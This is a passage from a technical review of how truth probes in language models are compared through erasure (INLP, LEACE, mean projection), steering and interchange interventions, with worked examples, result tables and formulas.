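*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats part of the BERT study with all three methods. The table gives word accuracy after each removal, with accuracy for the matching random control in brackets.

| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
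| Part of speech (fine) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than INLP, so the INLP result isn't evidence that BERT uses them. Mean projection and LEACE removed between 12 and 45 directions, while INLP removed several hundred. The random controls for these two newer methods had almost no effect, and removing the property always did more damage. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the labels back, accuracy returned to about 97% in every case with the newer methods, but only to 87% for dependencies with INLP.

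The comparison covers one model and three properties, and the published figures come from single runs. INLP was also unstable, and for fine part of speech the random control scored 56% in the original study but 5% in the repetition, largely because INLP needed more rounds the second time.

The erasure method can also change where a property seems to matter. In *LEACE*, removing part of speech from BERT with INLP did the most damage at layer 6, whereas removing it with LEACE did little damage before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. The LEACE result is more credible because LEACE deleted 17 dimensions and INLP deleted 360.

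### Twenty perpendicular truth probes

The same repeated removal works with CCS, which searches for a truth probe without labels. Each new CCS probe is trained on what remains after the directions of the earlier probes are removed. On UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, this gives at least twenty mutually perpendicular probes. Average accuracy declines only slightly from one probe to the next, with 92% for the first and 91% for the second. Removing the difference of means instead reduces both CCS and supervised probes to chance.

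The twenty probes could all come from a single truth variable. Suppose an activation has twenty entries, each equal to $t$ plus independent noise with standard deviation 0.5, where $t$ is $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones. The entries are perpendicular directions, and each one alone classifies 98% of statements correctly, so deleting one leaves nineteen that work equally well. The difference of means is $(2,2,\dots,2)$, and removing it subtracts the average entry from every entry. This cancels $t$ everywhere and leaves only noise, so that single direction held all the linearly available information about truth, even though twenty successive probes could each have found part of it.

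A 50% baseline is also too low for these accuracies. On some easy datasets, untrained probes with random directions average 75%, partly because the experimenter chooses which end of each direction means "true". Disagreement between the perpendicular probes would be evidence for several variables, for instance if they classified statements differently when a character's opinion in the prompt contradicted the truth.

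Even when a model has only one truth variable, whether one probe survives the removal of the other's direction can depend on which direction is removed. In the model with truth and formality, the difference-of-means probe A has direction $(1,0)$, and probe B, with direction $(0.8,-0.6)$, reads truth perfectly. Removing A's direction leaves $(0,\,0.8f)$, and B falls to chance. Removing B's direction leaves $(0.6t+f)(0.6,0.8)$, which still contains truth. If $f$ has a standard normal distribution, A's accuracy falls from 95% to 73%, well above chance.

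To delete everything that correlates with a probe's reading $w\cdot x$, an experimenter should remove the direction of its pattern, $u=\Sigma w/\lVert\Sigma w\rVert$, rather than the direction of its weights. The covariance between the remaining activation and the original reading is then $(I-uu^\top)\Sigma w=0$. B's pattern points along $(1,0)$, which is A's direction. A's direction is already a difference of means and should be used without multiplying it by $\Sigma$, so removing B's pattern is the same edit as ablating A's direction.

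### Erasing one type of truth

Ying and colleagues used erasure to test whether different types of truth share directions in Llama-3.3-70B. Their statements were definitional, empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"), or ethical. They erased the distinction between true and false for one type with LEACE, then trained new probes on the edited activations.

Accuracy fell to chance for probes of the erased type, but probes for the other types still separated their own true and false statements almost perfectly. A probe trained on one of these remaining types still worked on some of the others but failed completely on the rest, and which ones it failed on depended on which type had been erased.

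Ying and colleagues conclude that the types have partly overlapping sets of directions. To test this, they fitted a model that divides the activation space into subspaces, each shared by a group of domains. In this model, a probe transfers to a new domain to the extent that it relies on subspaces shared by its training domain and the new one, and erasing a domain deletes every subspace that domain uses. The best fit gave the most weight to subspaces shared by three to six domains, rather than to a subspace shared by all domains or to subspaces used by only one.

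If a probe still works on its own type after erasure, that is weaker evidence for separate variables than it seems, because LEACE removes only one direction when the label has two values. Suppose the difference between the true and false means is $(2,\,0)$ for empirical statements and $(2,\,0.2)$ for definitional ones, which are almost parallel. Erasing the first coordinate leaves the definitional means 0.2 apart. If activations hardly vary along the second coordinate, a new probe can still separate true from false definitional statements perfectly. The fitted model therefore overstates the effect of LEACE when it assumes that a whole shared subspace is removed. Failures to transfer between types after erasure are more informative, because they show that what remains readable differs between types.

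In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues looked for directions that work across all domains and directions that work in only one. Using a procedure they call stratified INLP, they first trained probes on all domains together and removed their directions one after another. The first of these directions was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain. They then removed directions that only some domains share, and trained probes on each domain separately. Most of the resulting directions were accurate on their own domain and near chance on the others. These are better candidates for distinct variables than the twenty CCS probes, because they don't give the same labels outside their own domains.

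### Failing probes and changed answers

In their erasure experiments, Ying and colleagues always measured the performance of another probe. They tested effects on the model's answers separately, by steering. A probe's failure after a removal shows only that the edit deleted information the probe needs. Evidence that the model uses the direction has to come from a change in what the model goes on to compute or output.

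When Elazar and colleagues removed phrase boundaries from BERT's representations, probes for them failed, but BERT's predictions stayed as good as before. Removal can also change a model's answers while a probe still works. This happens in the toy model whose later layers read only one of the two coordinates that carry truth, if that coordinate is removed and the probe uses the other.

In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), projecting a truth probe's direction out of the residual stream at layer 20 flipped the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. The paper then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many components of which few are active at once, to find what carried this effect. Removing the 16 components closest to the probe's direction flipped behaviour on 6.8% of statements, compared with 12.1% for 16 components that were both aligned with the probe and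 influential on the output, and 0.7% for 16 random ones. The components closest to a probe's direction are therefore not necessarily the ones through which that direction affects behaviour.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) directly compares two directions by removing each one, though it studies derailed replies rather than truth. The two directions, fitted on separate halves of the data, had a cosine of 0.82. Removing one reduced derailed replies from 21 to 9 out of 50, and removing the other reduced them from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction changed almost nothing. The similar reductions are only weak evidence that the two directions capture the same variable, because they match on a single output.

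### Why an unchanged answer is ambiguous

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a typical negative result. In a network that solves Sudokus and mazes, linear probes could decode many task variables, but removing the probes' directions had about as much effect as removing random ones. A removal can leave the output unchanged for several reasons even if the network uses these variables.

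Deleting a single probe's direction often leaves the variable readable, as the CCS experiments show. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore recommends training a new probe after every ablation. If the new probe can still read the variable, an unchanged output doesn't show whether the model needs it. The paper also warns that when a probe is trained on rescaled activations and then converted back to the original scale, the activations can vary less along its direction than along a random one, so ablating that direction barely changes the activations.

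*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) checks a removal with separate validation probes trained only on unedited activations, rather than with retrained probes, on the grounds that the model's own weights are fixed and cannot adapt to the edit either. These validation probes may miss a trace that the later layers still use, while a retrained probe may pick up traces that play no part in the later layers' computation. It seems sensible to run both checks, and to trust a negative result more when neither probe finds a trace.

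Even then, erasure removes only linear information. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that a nonlinear classifier could still recover gender from word vectors with 82% accuracy after mean projection. The later layers of a transformer are also nonlinear, so they may be able to use the information that remains.

Later layers can recompute an erased variable from other information in the activations. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from single layers of BERT and trained probes on the layers above. When they removed it from one of the first seven layers, with the input words visible, these probes lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of an object's spatial extent. One attention step later, a linear probe could explain 90.9% of the measure's variance, compared with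 91.2% without the erasure.

Information can also reach other tokens before the removal. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studied how a model's answer to one question influences its answer to the next. Removing a direction at one token and one layer left between 16% and 88% of this influence, depending on the model, because later tokens already carried part of it. Removing the direction at every position across a band of layers left at most 15%.

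To deal with recomputation, *LEACE* proposes concept scrubbing, which erases a label at every layer. The edits have to be fitted in order from the first layer, since each one changes the activations of later layers. Scrubbing part of speech raised LLaMA-7B's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. Truth is a much narrower concept, and the paper leaves open how well scrubbing works for narrow concepts. A fair comparison of two truth probes should remove both directions at the same layers and token positions. Otherwise, one probe may appear to matter more only because the model had fewer places to recompute that probe's variable.

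Suppose a model holds two copies of a variable and its later layers take whichever is larger. Removing one copy may then change nothing, and you have to remove both directions together to show that the model depends on the variable. Whole components of language models behave similarly. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer, another compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer), though the compensation was partial and noisy.

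Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this comes from opposition already present in the unedited model, rather than from a backup switching on. They studied four models that judge statements true or false. In each, one or two core neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict, and many later neurons opposed them. When they weakened the core signal, this opposition shrank roughly in proportion, so the verdict changed less than it would have from losing the core signal alone. Of the 81 later directions they examined, 52 opposed the core signal in this way and 16 reinforced it.

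Ablating a direction can hardly change a model's answer even when later layers use that direction. Ablation measures the net effect of everything those layers do with the direction, so the change is small if some neurons push toward an answer and others push against it almost equally. Measuring other outputs can help, because neurons that oppose the word "TRUE" may not cancel the direction's effect on, for example, the advice the model gives.

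Ahmad and colleagues also show that "removing" a direction can mean quite different changes to its value. They place every edit on a scale where $+1$ is the original value on a statement, $-1$ is the value on its partner with the opposite truth value, and $0$ is the midpoint. Suppose the value is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to 2 puts both statements at the midpoint, which removes the difference. Setting it to 0, as many ablations do, puts the true statement at $-2$, well past the false one, and the false statement at $+2$, which makes it look even more false. If another probe's values are centred on zero, the same ablation puts both statements at the midpoint. The two ablations would then have different effects even if both probes read the same variable. Setting each probe's value to its own midpoint avoids this problem.

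## Adding a direction: steering experiments that compare several truth probes

Removing a direction tests whether the model's output depends on the information along it. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, for example to make a false statement's activation resemble a true one's, and tests whether the output changes accordingly. Several groups have each used a single steering test to compare several truth probes. They mostly wanted to find which probe's direction has the largest effect, but their results also show how hard it is to tell from steering whether two probes capture the same variable.

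### Making false statements look true

In an early comparison, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B a prompt with three claims, each about the meaning of a Spanish word. The first claim, that "fruta" means "goat", was labeled FALSE, and the second, that "carne" means "meat", was labeled TRUE. The prompt stopped where the third claim's label should go, so the model's next word was its label for that claim.

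While the model processed the third claim, they added a vector $\theta$ to the activations at the claim's last word and full stop. They did this at every layer where whole-state patching had shown that these activations affect the answer (up to layer 15 in the 13B model). They set the length of $\theta$ to the calibrated step, so that adding it to the average activation for false statements gives the same probe output as the average activation for true ones. For true claims they subtracted $\theta$ instead.

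They measured $PD=P(\text{TRUE})-P(\text{FALSE})$. Let $PD^+$ and $PD^-$ be its averages over true and false claims in the unedited model, and let an asterisk mark the averages after the intervention. The normalised indirect effect (NIE) is

$$\frac{PD^-_*-PD^-}{PD^+-PD^-}\ \ (\text{false}\to\text{true}),\qquad \frac{PD^+_*-PD^+}{PD^--PD^+}\ \ (\text{true}\to\text{false}).$$

Suppose $PD$ averages $-0.6$ on false claims and $0.8$ on true ones, and adding $\theta$ raises the average on false claims to $0.1$. The NIE is then $0.7/1.4=0.5$. An NIE of 0 means the intervention has no effect, and an NIE of 1 means the model labels false claims TRUE as confidently as it does true ones.

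The probes were trained on statements about cities (such as the Chicago sentence), comparisons of numbers, or a control set of likely and unlikely text. None of the training data included Spanish words.

| Training data | Probe | 13B, false→true | 13B, true→false | 70B, false→true | 70B, true→false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
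| Cities, with negations | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
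| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The three kinds of truth probe classified the Spanish claims about equally well, yet their false-to-true effects on the smaller model ranged from 0.07 to 0.85. Excluding the control set, the difference of means had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons. Accuracy predicted the effect poorly even among probes of one type. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on Spanish claims but reduced the difference-of-means effect on the 13B model from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and do not explain it.

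The calibrated step gives the difference of means a small advantage. For a unit direction $d$, the step's length is $d\cdot(\mu^+-\mu^-)$, which is greatest when $d$ points along the difference of means. The length of a logistic step is that maximum multiplied by the cosine between the two directions. For honesty directions, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports average cosines of 0.94 on a Llama model and 0.80 on a Qwen model, so the logistic step would be 6% or 20% shorter. That is far too little to explain an effect of 0.13 compared with one of 0.77, unless the directions in LLaMA-2 are much further apart.

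The intervention was also larger than "one calibrated step" suggests. The residual stream is a running sum, so a vector added at an early layer is still there when another is added at the next. Unless the layers in between counteract the earlier additions, the total shift is several steps long, and a first-order prediction may be quite inaccurate.

On the 70B model, the truth probes' ten directions all scored between 0.89 and 1.03 on the true-to-false test, while on the 13B model the same ten recipes ranged from 0.13 to 0.97. The larger model may have a more unified truth variable, as Marks and Tegmark's other experiments suggest. But the scores could also be close because a difference between two probabilities cannot go below $-1$, so any sufficiently strong intervention gives about the same score. The log odds have no such limit and could have shown whether some of the ten directions had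 stronger effects than others.

### A direction from text that is neither true nor false

The control set consists of nonfactual passages, each ending in either the most probable next token according to LLaMA-13B or the hundredth most probable. A probe fitted to this set learns to recognise likely text, and it does worse than chance on some of the true/false datasets, especially where likely text tends to be false. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false.

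The difference-of-means direction from this set still had an effect of 0.70 on false Spanish claims in the 13B model, and 0.62 on average over both tests. The direction from "larger than" statements scored 0.71 on the same false claims. The two directions look interchangeable on that test alone, although the first comes from a probe that tracks how predictable a text is and the second from one that tracks truth. So real directions can also match in their effect on one output without carrying the same variable.

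Marks and Tegmark suspect that the 0.95 correlation between truth and probability on the Spanish claims is responsible. That leaves at least two possibilities. The model's answer may depend partly on how plausible the claim looks, in which case likelihood is a separate variable that also affects the answer. Or the direction fitted to likely text may have a component along the truth direction, and this component causes the effect. In either case, we would expect false claims to get the label TRUE more often.

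More measurements begin to distinguish the two directions. In the 70B model, the "larger than" and likely-text directions again score about the same on false claims (0.67 and 0.68), but on true claims they score 1.01 and 0.27. A cleaner test would use an output that depends on plausibility and not on truth, such as the model's answer when asked whether a sentence is the kind of thing people often write.

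### Reading the effect in a later sentence

Schouten and colleagues reused this intervention but looked for its effect in a different sentence from the one they edited. Their inputs begin with a school science question, such as whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. Premises follow, one of which describes the statement "December is during the winter for New York" as correct. The inputs end with a hypothesis that describes one of the two answers as correct. The premises entail the hypothesis if it names December and contradict it if it names June.

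They shifted the premises' activations in layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, at the word "correct" and the full stop after it. They then applied the probe to the hypothesis, along the same direction. They compared a logistic probe, a difference-of-means probe and contrast-consistent reflection (CCR), their own variant of CCS. CCR looks for a unit vector $\theta$ such that the activation $x^-$ of a negated statement, reflected in the plane perpendicular to $\theta$, lands as close as possible to the activation $x^+$ of the affirmed one. Its loss is the average of

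$$\lVert x^+-(I-2\theta\theta^\top)x^-\rVert^2=\lVert x^+-x^-\rVert^2+4(\theta\cdot x^+)(\theta\cdot x^-).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\theta$, so the method picks the direction along which a statement and its negation get large readings of opposite sign. The best $\theta$ is an eigenvector of a fixed matrix (the symmetric part of the average of $x^+x^{-\top}$), so it is normally unique up to sign. This explains why CCR runs from different random seeds agreed with each other, unlike CCS runs.

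When Schouten and colleagues moved affirmed premises towards "false", the probe gave a lower probability to entailed hypotheses and a higher probability to contradicted ones. These opposite changes are the best feature of the design, because an intervention that only made all later text look more incorrect would have moved both probabilities in the same direction.

The largest change from steering was a fall of about ten percentage points, for entailed hypotheses. Changing "correct" to "incorrect" in the premise lowers the difference-of-means probe's average reading of these hypotheses from 0.86 to 0.58 at the layer where this probe is most accurate. Steering had roughly a third of the effect of editing the text. Other directions, tokens or layers may carry the rest of the premise's effect.

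The logistic regression direction had the smallest effect of the three, even though its probe was the most accurate (98%, against 93% for the difference of means and 92% for CCR). Here all the pushes had the same length, so a shorter push cannot explain the smaller effect. This strengthens Marks and Tegmark's similar result. The smaller effect also fits the theory that logistic weights tilt away from the direction in which truth moves the activation.

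The logistic result is ambiguous because this experiment uses each direction twice, to set the push at the premise and to take the reading at the hypothesis. The push along the logistic direction could change the model less, or the reading could pick up less of the change. The readings also respond to more than logic. A premise unrelated to the hypothesis shifted the logistic probe's reading 48% as much as a relevant one did, compared with 60% for the difference of means and 66% for CCR.

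Reading along the *other* probe's direction would separate the two jobs, and it would also test sameness. Schouten and colleagues do not report such a comparison. Let $E_{PQ}$ be the change in probe $Q$'s reading of the hypothesis after a push along probe $P$'s direction at the premise. Suppose that both pushes act on a single variable and both readings depend only on that variable. For small pushes, each effect is then the product of how strongly the push moves the variable and how strongly the reading responds to it, $E_{PQ}=a_P\,b_Q$, and so

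$$E_{AA}\,E_{BB}=E_{AB}\,E_{BA}.$$

For example, pushing along A might lower A's reading by 10 points, and pushing along B might lower B's reading by 4. If the probes capture one shared variable, the effect of pushing along A on B's reading and the effect of pushing along B on A's reading must multiply to 40, for instance 8 and 5. Both of these effects are zero if the probes capture two variables that the model carries forward separately.

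The equation can also hold for two different variables if the model combines them later in its computation. For example, a premise's truth and the confidence of its wording might both feed into a single judgment of the hypothesis, so steering either one would act only through that judgment. Testing a different kind of hypothesis, such as one about how sure the speaker sounded, would show whether the model represented two variables at the premise.

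### General and domain-specific directions

Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along one general truth direction and 14 domain-specific ones. They found these directions with stratified INLP, which first removes directions shared by all kinds of truth and then fits new probes to each kind separately. In this experiment, they removed ten general directions before fitting the domain-specific ones. The training data covered the five types of statement from their erasure experiments, a set of sycophantic answers (in which the model abandons its own answer for the user's), and several older datasets of factual claims.

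The test set had 1,024 factual questions with verified answers. For each question $q$ they paired the correct answer $a^+$ with a wrong answer $a^-$ borrowed from another question of the same type, so that a person's name competes with another person's name. The output contrast was

$$\log P(a^+\mid q)-\log P(a^-\mid q).$$

Ying and colleagues added $\alpha d$ to a bias term in layer 15, which shifts the activation at every token, and used a single strength, $\alpha=-2$. The domain-specific directions raised the contrast by 0.05 on average, which increases the odds of the correct answer by about 5%. The general direction lowered the contrast by 0.07, which reduces those odds by about 7%. They describe the effects as modest because the interventions changed the model's confidence but did not reliably flip its answers.

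The size of the effect depended on how strongly the model favored the correct answer before steering. In the tenth of questions where the model favored it least, steering had almost no effect. In the tenth where the model favored it most, domain-specific directions added about 0.10 and the general one subtracted about 0.11. The helpful directions lowered the probability of the wrong answer and left the correct answer's probability unchanged.

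This pattern leaves open whether the directions carry truth or confidence. If a push only sharpened the model's preferences, multiplying every log odds by $1+\varepsilon$, the contrast would rise most where it was already high and barely move where the two answers were close, which is roughly what happened. A confidence direction would also strengthen wrong answers that the model strongly prefers, so a better test would use popular misconceptions as the alternative answers instead of randomly borrowed names.

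Ying and colleagues offer two explanations for the general direction's negative effect. One is that the test questions are factual, like most of the training data behind the domain-specific directions, whereas the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy hurt the answers even more than the general one, which supports this explanation. If it is right, the general direction should do better on questions where a user insists on a wrong answer.

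Their other explanation is that a general direction is only a sum of domain-specific ones, and that the model uses the parts but not the sum. This fits the experiment less well. The procedure removes the general directions before it fits the domain-specific ones, so the two groups are perpendicular, and no combination of the 14 domain-specific directions they tested adds up to the general direction. Also, to first order, adding a sum of directions has the sum of their separate effects, so a model that responds to the parts also responds to the sum unless those effects cancel.

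The contributions did not cancel. The output is evidently sensitive to the general direction, since an average effect of $-0.07$ is larger in magnitude than one of $+0.05$. This counts against Ying and colleagues' suggestion that general directions may play no part in the mechanism behind truthful answers. But pushing along the general direction moves this contrast the wrong way, so its effect on this output does not match that of the typical domain-specific direction. The choice of vector may also contribute to the negative effect. A probe that must work in every domain has many unrelated features to cancel, and a push along its weights disturbs those features. Repeating the experiment along the probe's pattern (the direction in which activations move together with its reading) would show how much of the negative effect remains.

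Directions also need to be compared at more than one strength, because their ranking could change. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) steered along a learned correctness direction at 20 strengths, from $-5$ to $5$. On 617 held-out questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, the share of correct answers differed by 9.1 percentage points between the two extremes. Random and perpendicular directions made no significant difference, so the effect depended on the direction of the push, not only its size. Testing both signs matters most when the result is null. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), small pushes along a truth direction left the rate of truthful answers at zero. The rate was already zero without steering, so the experiment could only have detected an increase.

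### Separating the truth effect from a general disturbance

Adding a direction to a model's activations can change the probability of every possible continuation, even if the direction has nothing to do with truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) designed the steering test in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* to address this problem. They ran it on all 48 combinations of 16 open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and three datasets, about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words.

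They compared the directions of four probes:

- a difference-of-means probe;
- TTPD, which fits a direction for truth and another for whether the statement contains a negation;
- a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that they trained to separate true statements from everything else using the last token;
- sAwMIL, their own method, which does the same but learns from all the tokens of a statement which ones carry the signal.

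For the SVM and sAwMIL, "everything else" includes statements about invented places, drugs and words, which a model could not know to be true or false.

They added $\alpha\theta$ to, or subtracted it from, the activation at the word just before the answer, such as the second "in" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". For each probe, they set $\alpha$ to 1 or 3 times the standard deviation of its scores on separate calibration data.

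This calibration differs from Marks and Tegmark's, in which one step is the gap between the class averages. With a unit direction and equal numbers of true and false statements, a probe that separates them cleanly has readings whose standard deviation is about half that gap. A dose of 1 is then half of Marks and Tegmark's step, and a dose of 3 is one and a half steps. Noise in the readings increases the standard deviation, so the same dose gives a longer push. In the earlier toy model with truth and formality, a push of one standard deviation raises truth by 1.17 along the difference-of-means probe and by 1 along the probe that reads truth perfectly. Marks and Tegmark's steps would have raised it equally along both.

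To isolate the effect on truth, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used a difference-in-differences design, which economists use to separate the effect of a policy from a trend that affects everyone. For each statement they recorded the change $\Delta$ in log probability for the correct continuation $c$ and for a random continuation $r$ of the same length, after a positive and after a negative push. The quantity of interest is

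$$\beta_3=(\Delta_c^+-\Delta_c^-)-(\Delta_r^+-\Delta_r^-).$$

Suppose the positive push raises the correct continuation's log probability by 0.3 and the negative push lowers it by 0.2, while the random continuation moves by $+0.1$ and $-0.1$. Then $\beta_3=0.5-0.2=0.3$. If the push affects both continuations equally, $\beta_3$ is zero, however large the effect. To compare models, they divided the absolute value of $\beta_3$ by the residual standard deviation of the fit and called the result the normalised interaction effect (NIE). It shares only its abbreviation with Marks and Tegmark's NIE.

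| Direction | Effect, dose 1 | Effect, dose 3 | Significant, dose 1 | Significant, dose 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.068 | 0.155 | 7 of 48 | 24 of 48 |
| SVM | 0.253 | 0.334 | 28 of 48 | 34 of 48 |
| TTPD | 0.329 | 0.411 | 32 of 48 | 40 of 48 |
| sAwMIL | 0.350 | 0.439 | 33 of 48 | 41 of 48 |

TTPD and sAwMIL have nearly the same average effect size, and their confidence intervals overlap. However, sAwMIL carried over well to datasets it had not seen, whereas TTPD was less accurate and its accuracy dropped further on new data. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that TTPD's direction has a real effect but is noisy. It remains unclear whether the two probes capture the same variable, because the table gives only average absolute effects. A direction that makes correct answers less likely therefore scores as well as one that makes them more likely. The effects of both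 probes also vary a lot between combinations, with an estimated standard deviation of about 0.27. If the two directions carried one variable, their signed effects should rise and fall together across the 48 combinations, which one could check with data from the same experiment.

The control also has a weakness because it matches the correct continuation only in length. A direction that promotes any sensible country name over random words would produce a significant $\beta_3$ without distinguishing Latvia from Estonia. Ying and colleagues avoided this by using wrong answers of the same type as the correct one, which would be straightforward to combine with the difference-in-differences design.

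The difference of means came last in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's comparison, although it had done best in Marks and Tegmark's. The two experiments differ in their models, doses and rival probes, but where the direction was added and which output was measured probably matter more. Marks and Tegmark added the direction at the end of a complete statement and measured whether the model judged the statement true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added it before the statement had a truth value and measured which word the model would use to complete it. A direction that separates complete true statements from complete false ones need not be the one that helps a model retrieve "Latvia". Running both tests on one model, with the same directions and doses, would show whether the ranking reverses with the task.

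## Swapping a value between inputs: interchange interventions and distributed alignment search

In a steering experiment, the experimenter chooses how far to push the activation. An interchange intervention instead copies the value from a run on another input, so the experimenter can predict the model's answer for each pair of inputs and count how often the prediction is correct. The experimenter can also start from the predictions and search for a direction along which swapping values produces the predicted answers.

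### Two statements and a prediction

Suppose a probe with unit direction $d$ gives a reading of $-2$ on the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada." and $3$ on the true statement "The city of Toronto is in Canada." The experimenter runs the model on the Chicago statement (the base), adds $5d$ to the activation at the full stop, and lets the later layers finish the computation. The edit raises the reading to $3$, its value in the Toronto run (the source), and leaves the part of the activation perpendicular to $d$ unchanged. If the model represents truth along $d$ and uses that representation to choose its label, it should now label the Chicago statement TRUE.

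Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, derive such predictions from a *high-level causal model*, a small program that may or may not describe what the network computes. The simplest program for this task has one intermediate variable $T$, which is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and it outputs TRUE if $T=1$. Swapping $T$ between two statements changes the program's output if they differ in truth value and leaves it the same if they don't. Swapping the value along $d$ should have the same effect on the network's answer. Pairs with the same truth value matter too, because a direction that carries the name of the city could change the answer even when both statements are true.

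A program with two variables gives a harder test. Suppose half of the prompts ask for the correct label ($H=1$) and half for the opposite one ($H=0$), so the program outputs TRUE if $T=H$ and FALSE otherwise. Swapping $T$ replaces the base's truth value with the source's but keeps the base's instruction. Inserting a true statement's value into a prompt that asks for the opposite label should therefore produce FALSE, so a direction that only promotes the word "TRUE" fails the test.

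Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the program give the same output:

$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\text{network's output after swap } i=\text{program's output after swap } i\big].$$

An IIA of 0.5 may not show that the model uses a direction. If half of the swaps should change the answer and the model labels the base statements correctly, a direction that the model ignores also scores 0.5. The score therefore needs a baseline from random directions.

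A swap always gives the activation a value along $d$ that the model has computed for some real input, but steering may not. For example, if readings on real statements range from $-3$ to 4 and the experimenter adds $10d$, the new reading lies outside the range that the later layers received in training. A swap can still produce an unnatural activation, because the new value along $d$ may never occur with the rest of the base activation on a real input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with natural activations that fill a circle of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from $(r,0)$ and the second from $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which lies outside the circle.

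### Learning which direction to swap

The choice of direction can decide whether a swap confirms a hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues show this with a tiny network that outputs "yes" if two inputs $p$ and $q$ are both 1. Its hidden activation is

$$h=p\,(0.94,\,0.34)+q\,(-0.34,\,0.94),$$

and it answers "yes" if $h_1+h_2>1.8$. Take $p=0,\,q=1$ as the base and $p=q=1$ as the source. A program that swaps $p$ predicts "yes". Swapping the first neuron gives $h=(0.60,\,0.94)$, whose sum is 1.54, so the network answers "no". Swapping along $(0.94,\,0.34)$ gives $(0.60,\,1.28)$, whose sum is 1.88, and the network answers "yes". The network does contain the variable $p$, but no single neuron holds it.

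Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues propose, finds such directions by gradient descent:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions $k$. Start with a random rotation matrix $R$, as large as the activation.
2. Draw a base and a source input and record their activations $x_b$ and $x_s$.
3. Rotate both activations, copy the first $k$ entries of $Rx_s$ into $Rx_b$, and rotate back. If $M$ is the diagonal matrix with ones in its first $k$ places and zeros elsewhere, the result is
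$$x'=R^\top\big[(I-M)Rx_b+MRx_s\big].$$
4. Finish the base run from $x'$. The program supplies the answer $c$ that the swap should produce, and the loss is $-\log P(c)$.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $R$ and take a small step downhill, keeping $R$ a rotation. The language model's weights stay fixed. Repeat with new pairs.

The first $k$ rows of $R$ then span the subspace DAS found. When $k=1$, the subspace is a single direction $d$, and the swap is the same as the one along a probe.

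The first-order theory shows what kind of direction this search favors. With $\Delta=x_s-x_b$ and $g$ the gradient of the output contrast, a swap along $d$ has the effect $(d\cdot\Delta)(g\cdot d)$. For one pair of inputs, the unit direction with the largest effect points halfway between $\Delta$ and $g$, and the effect is

$$\tfrac12\big(g\cdot\Delta+\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\big),$$

which is at least as large as the effect $g\cdot\Delta$ of replacing the whole activation. In the earlier example with $\Delta=(1,0)$ and $g=(1,1)$, swaps along either of these directions had an effect of 1. A swap along the direction between them has an effect of 1.21. DAS therefore mixes the direction in which activations move with the one to which later layers are sensitive. If these two are nearly perpendicular, a difference-of-means direction that captures truth perfectly will have a cosine of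 only about 0.7 with the DAS direction.

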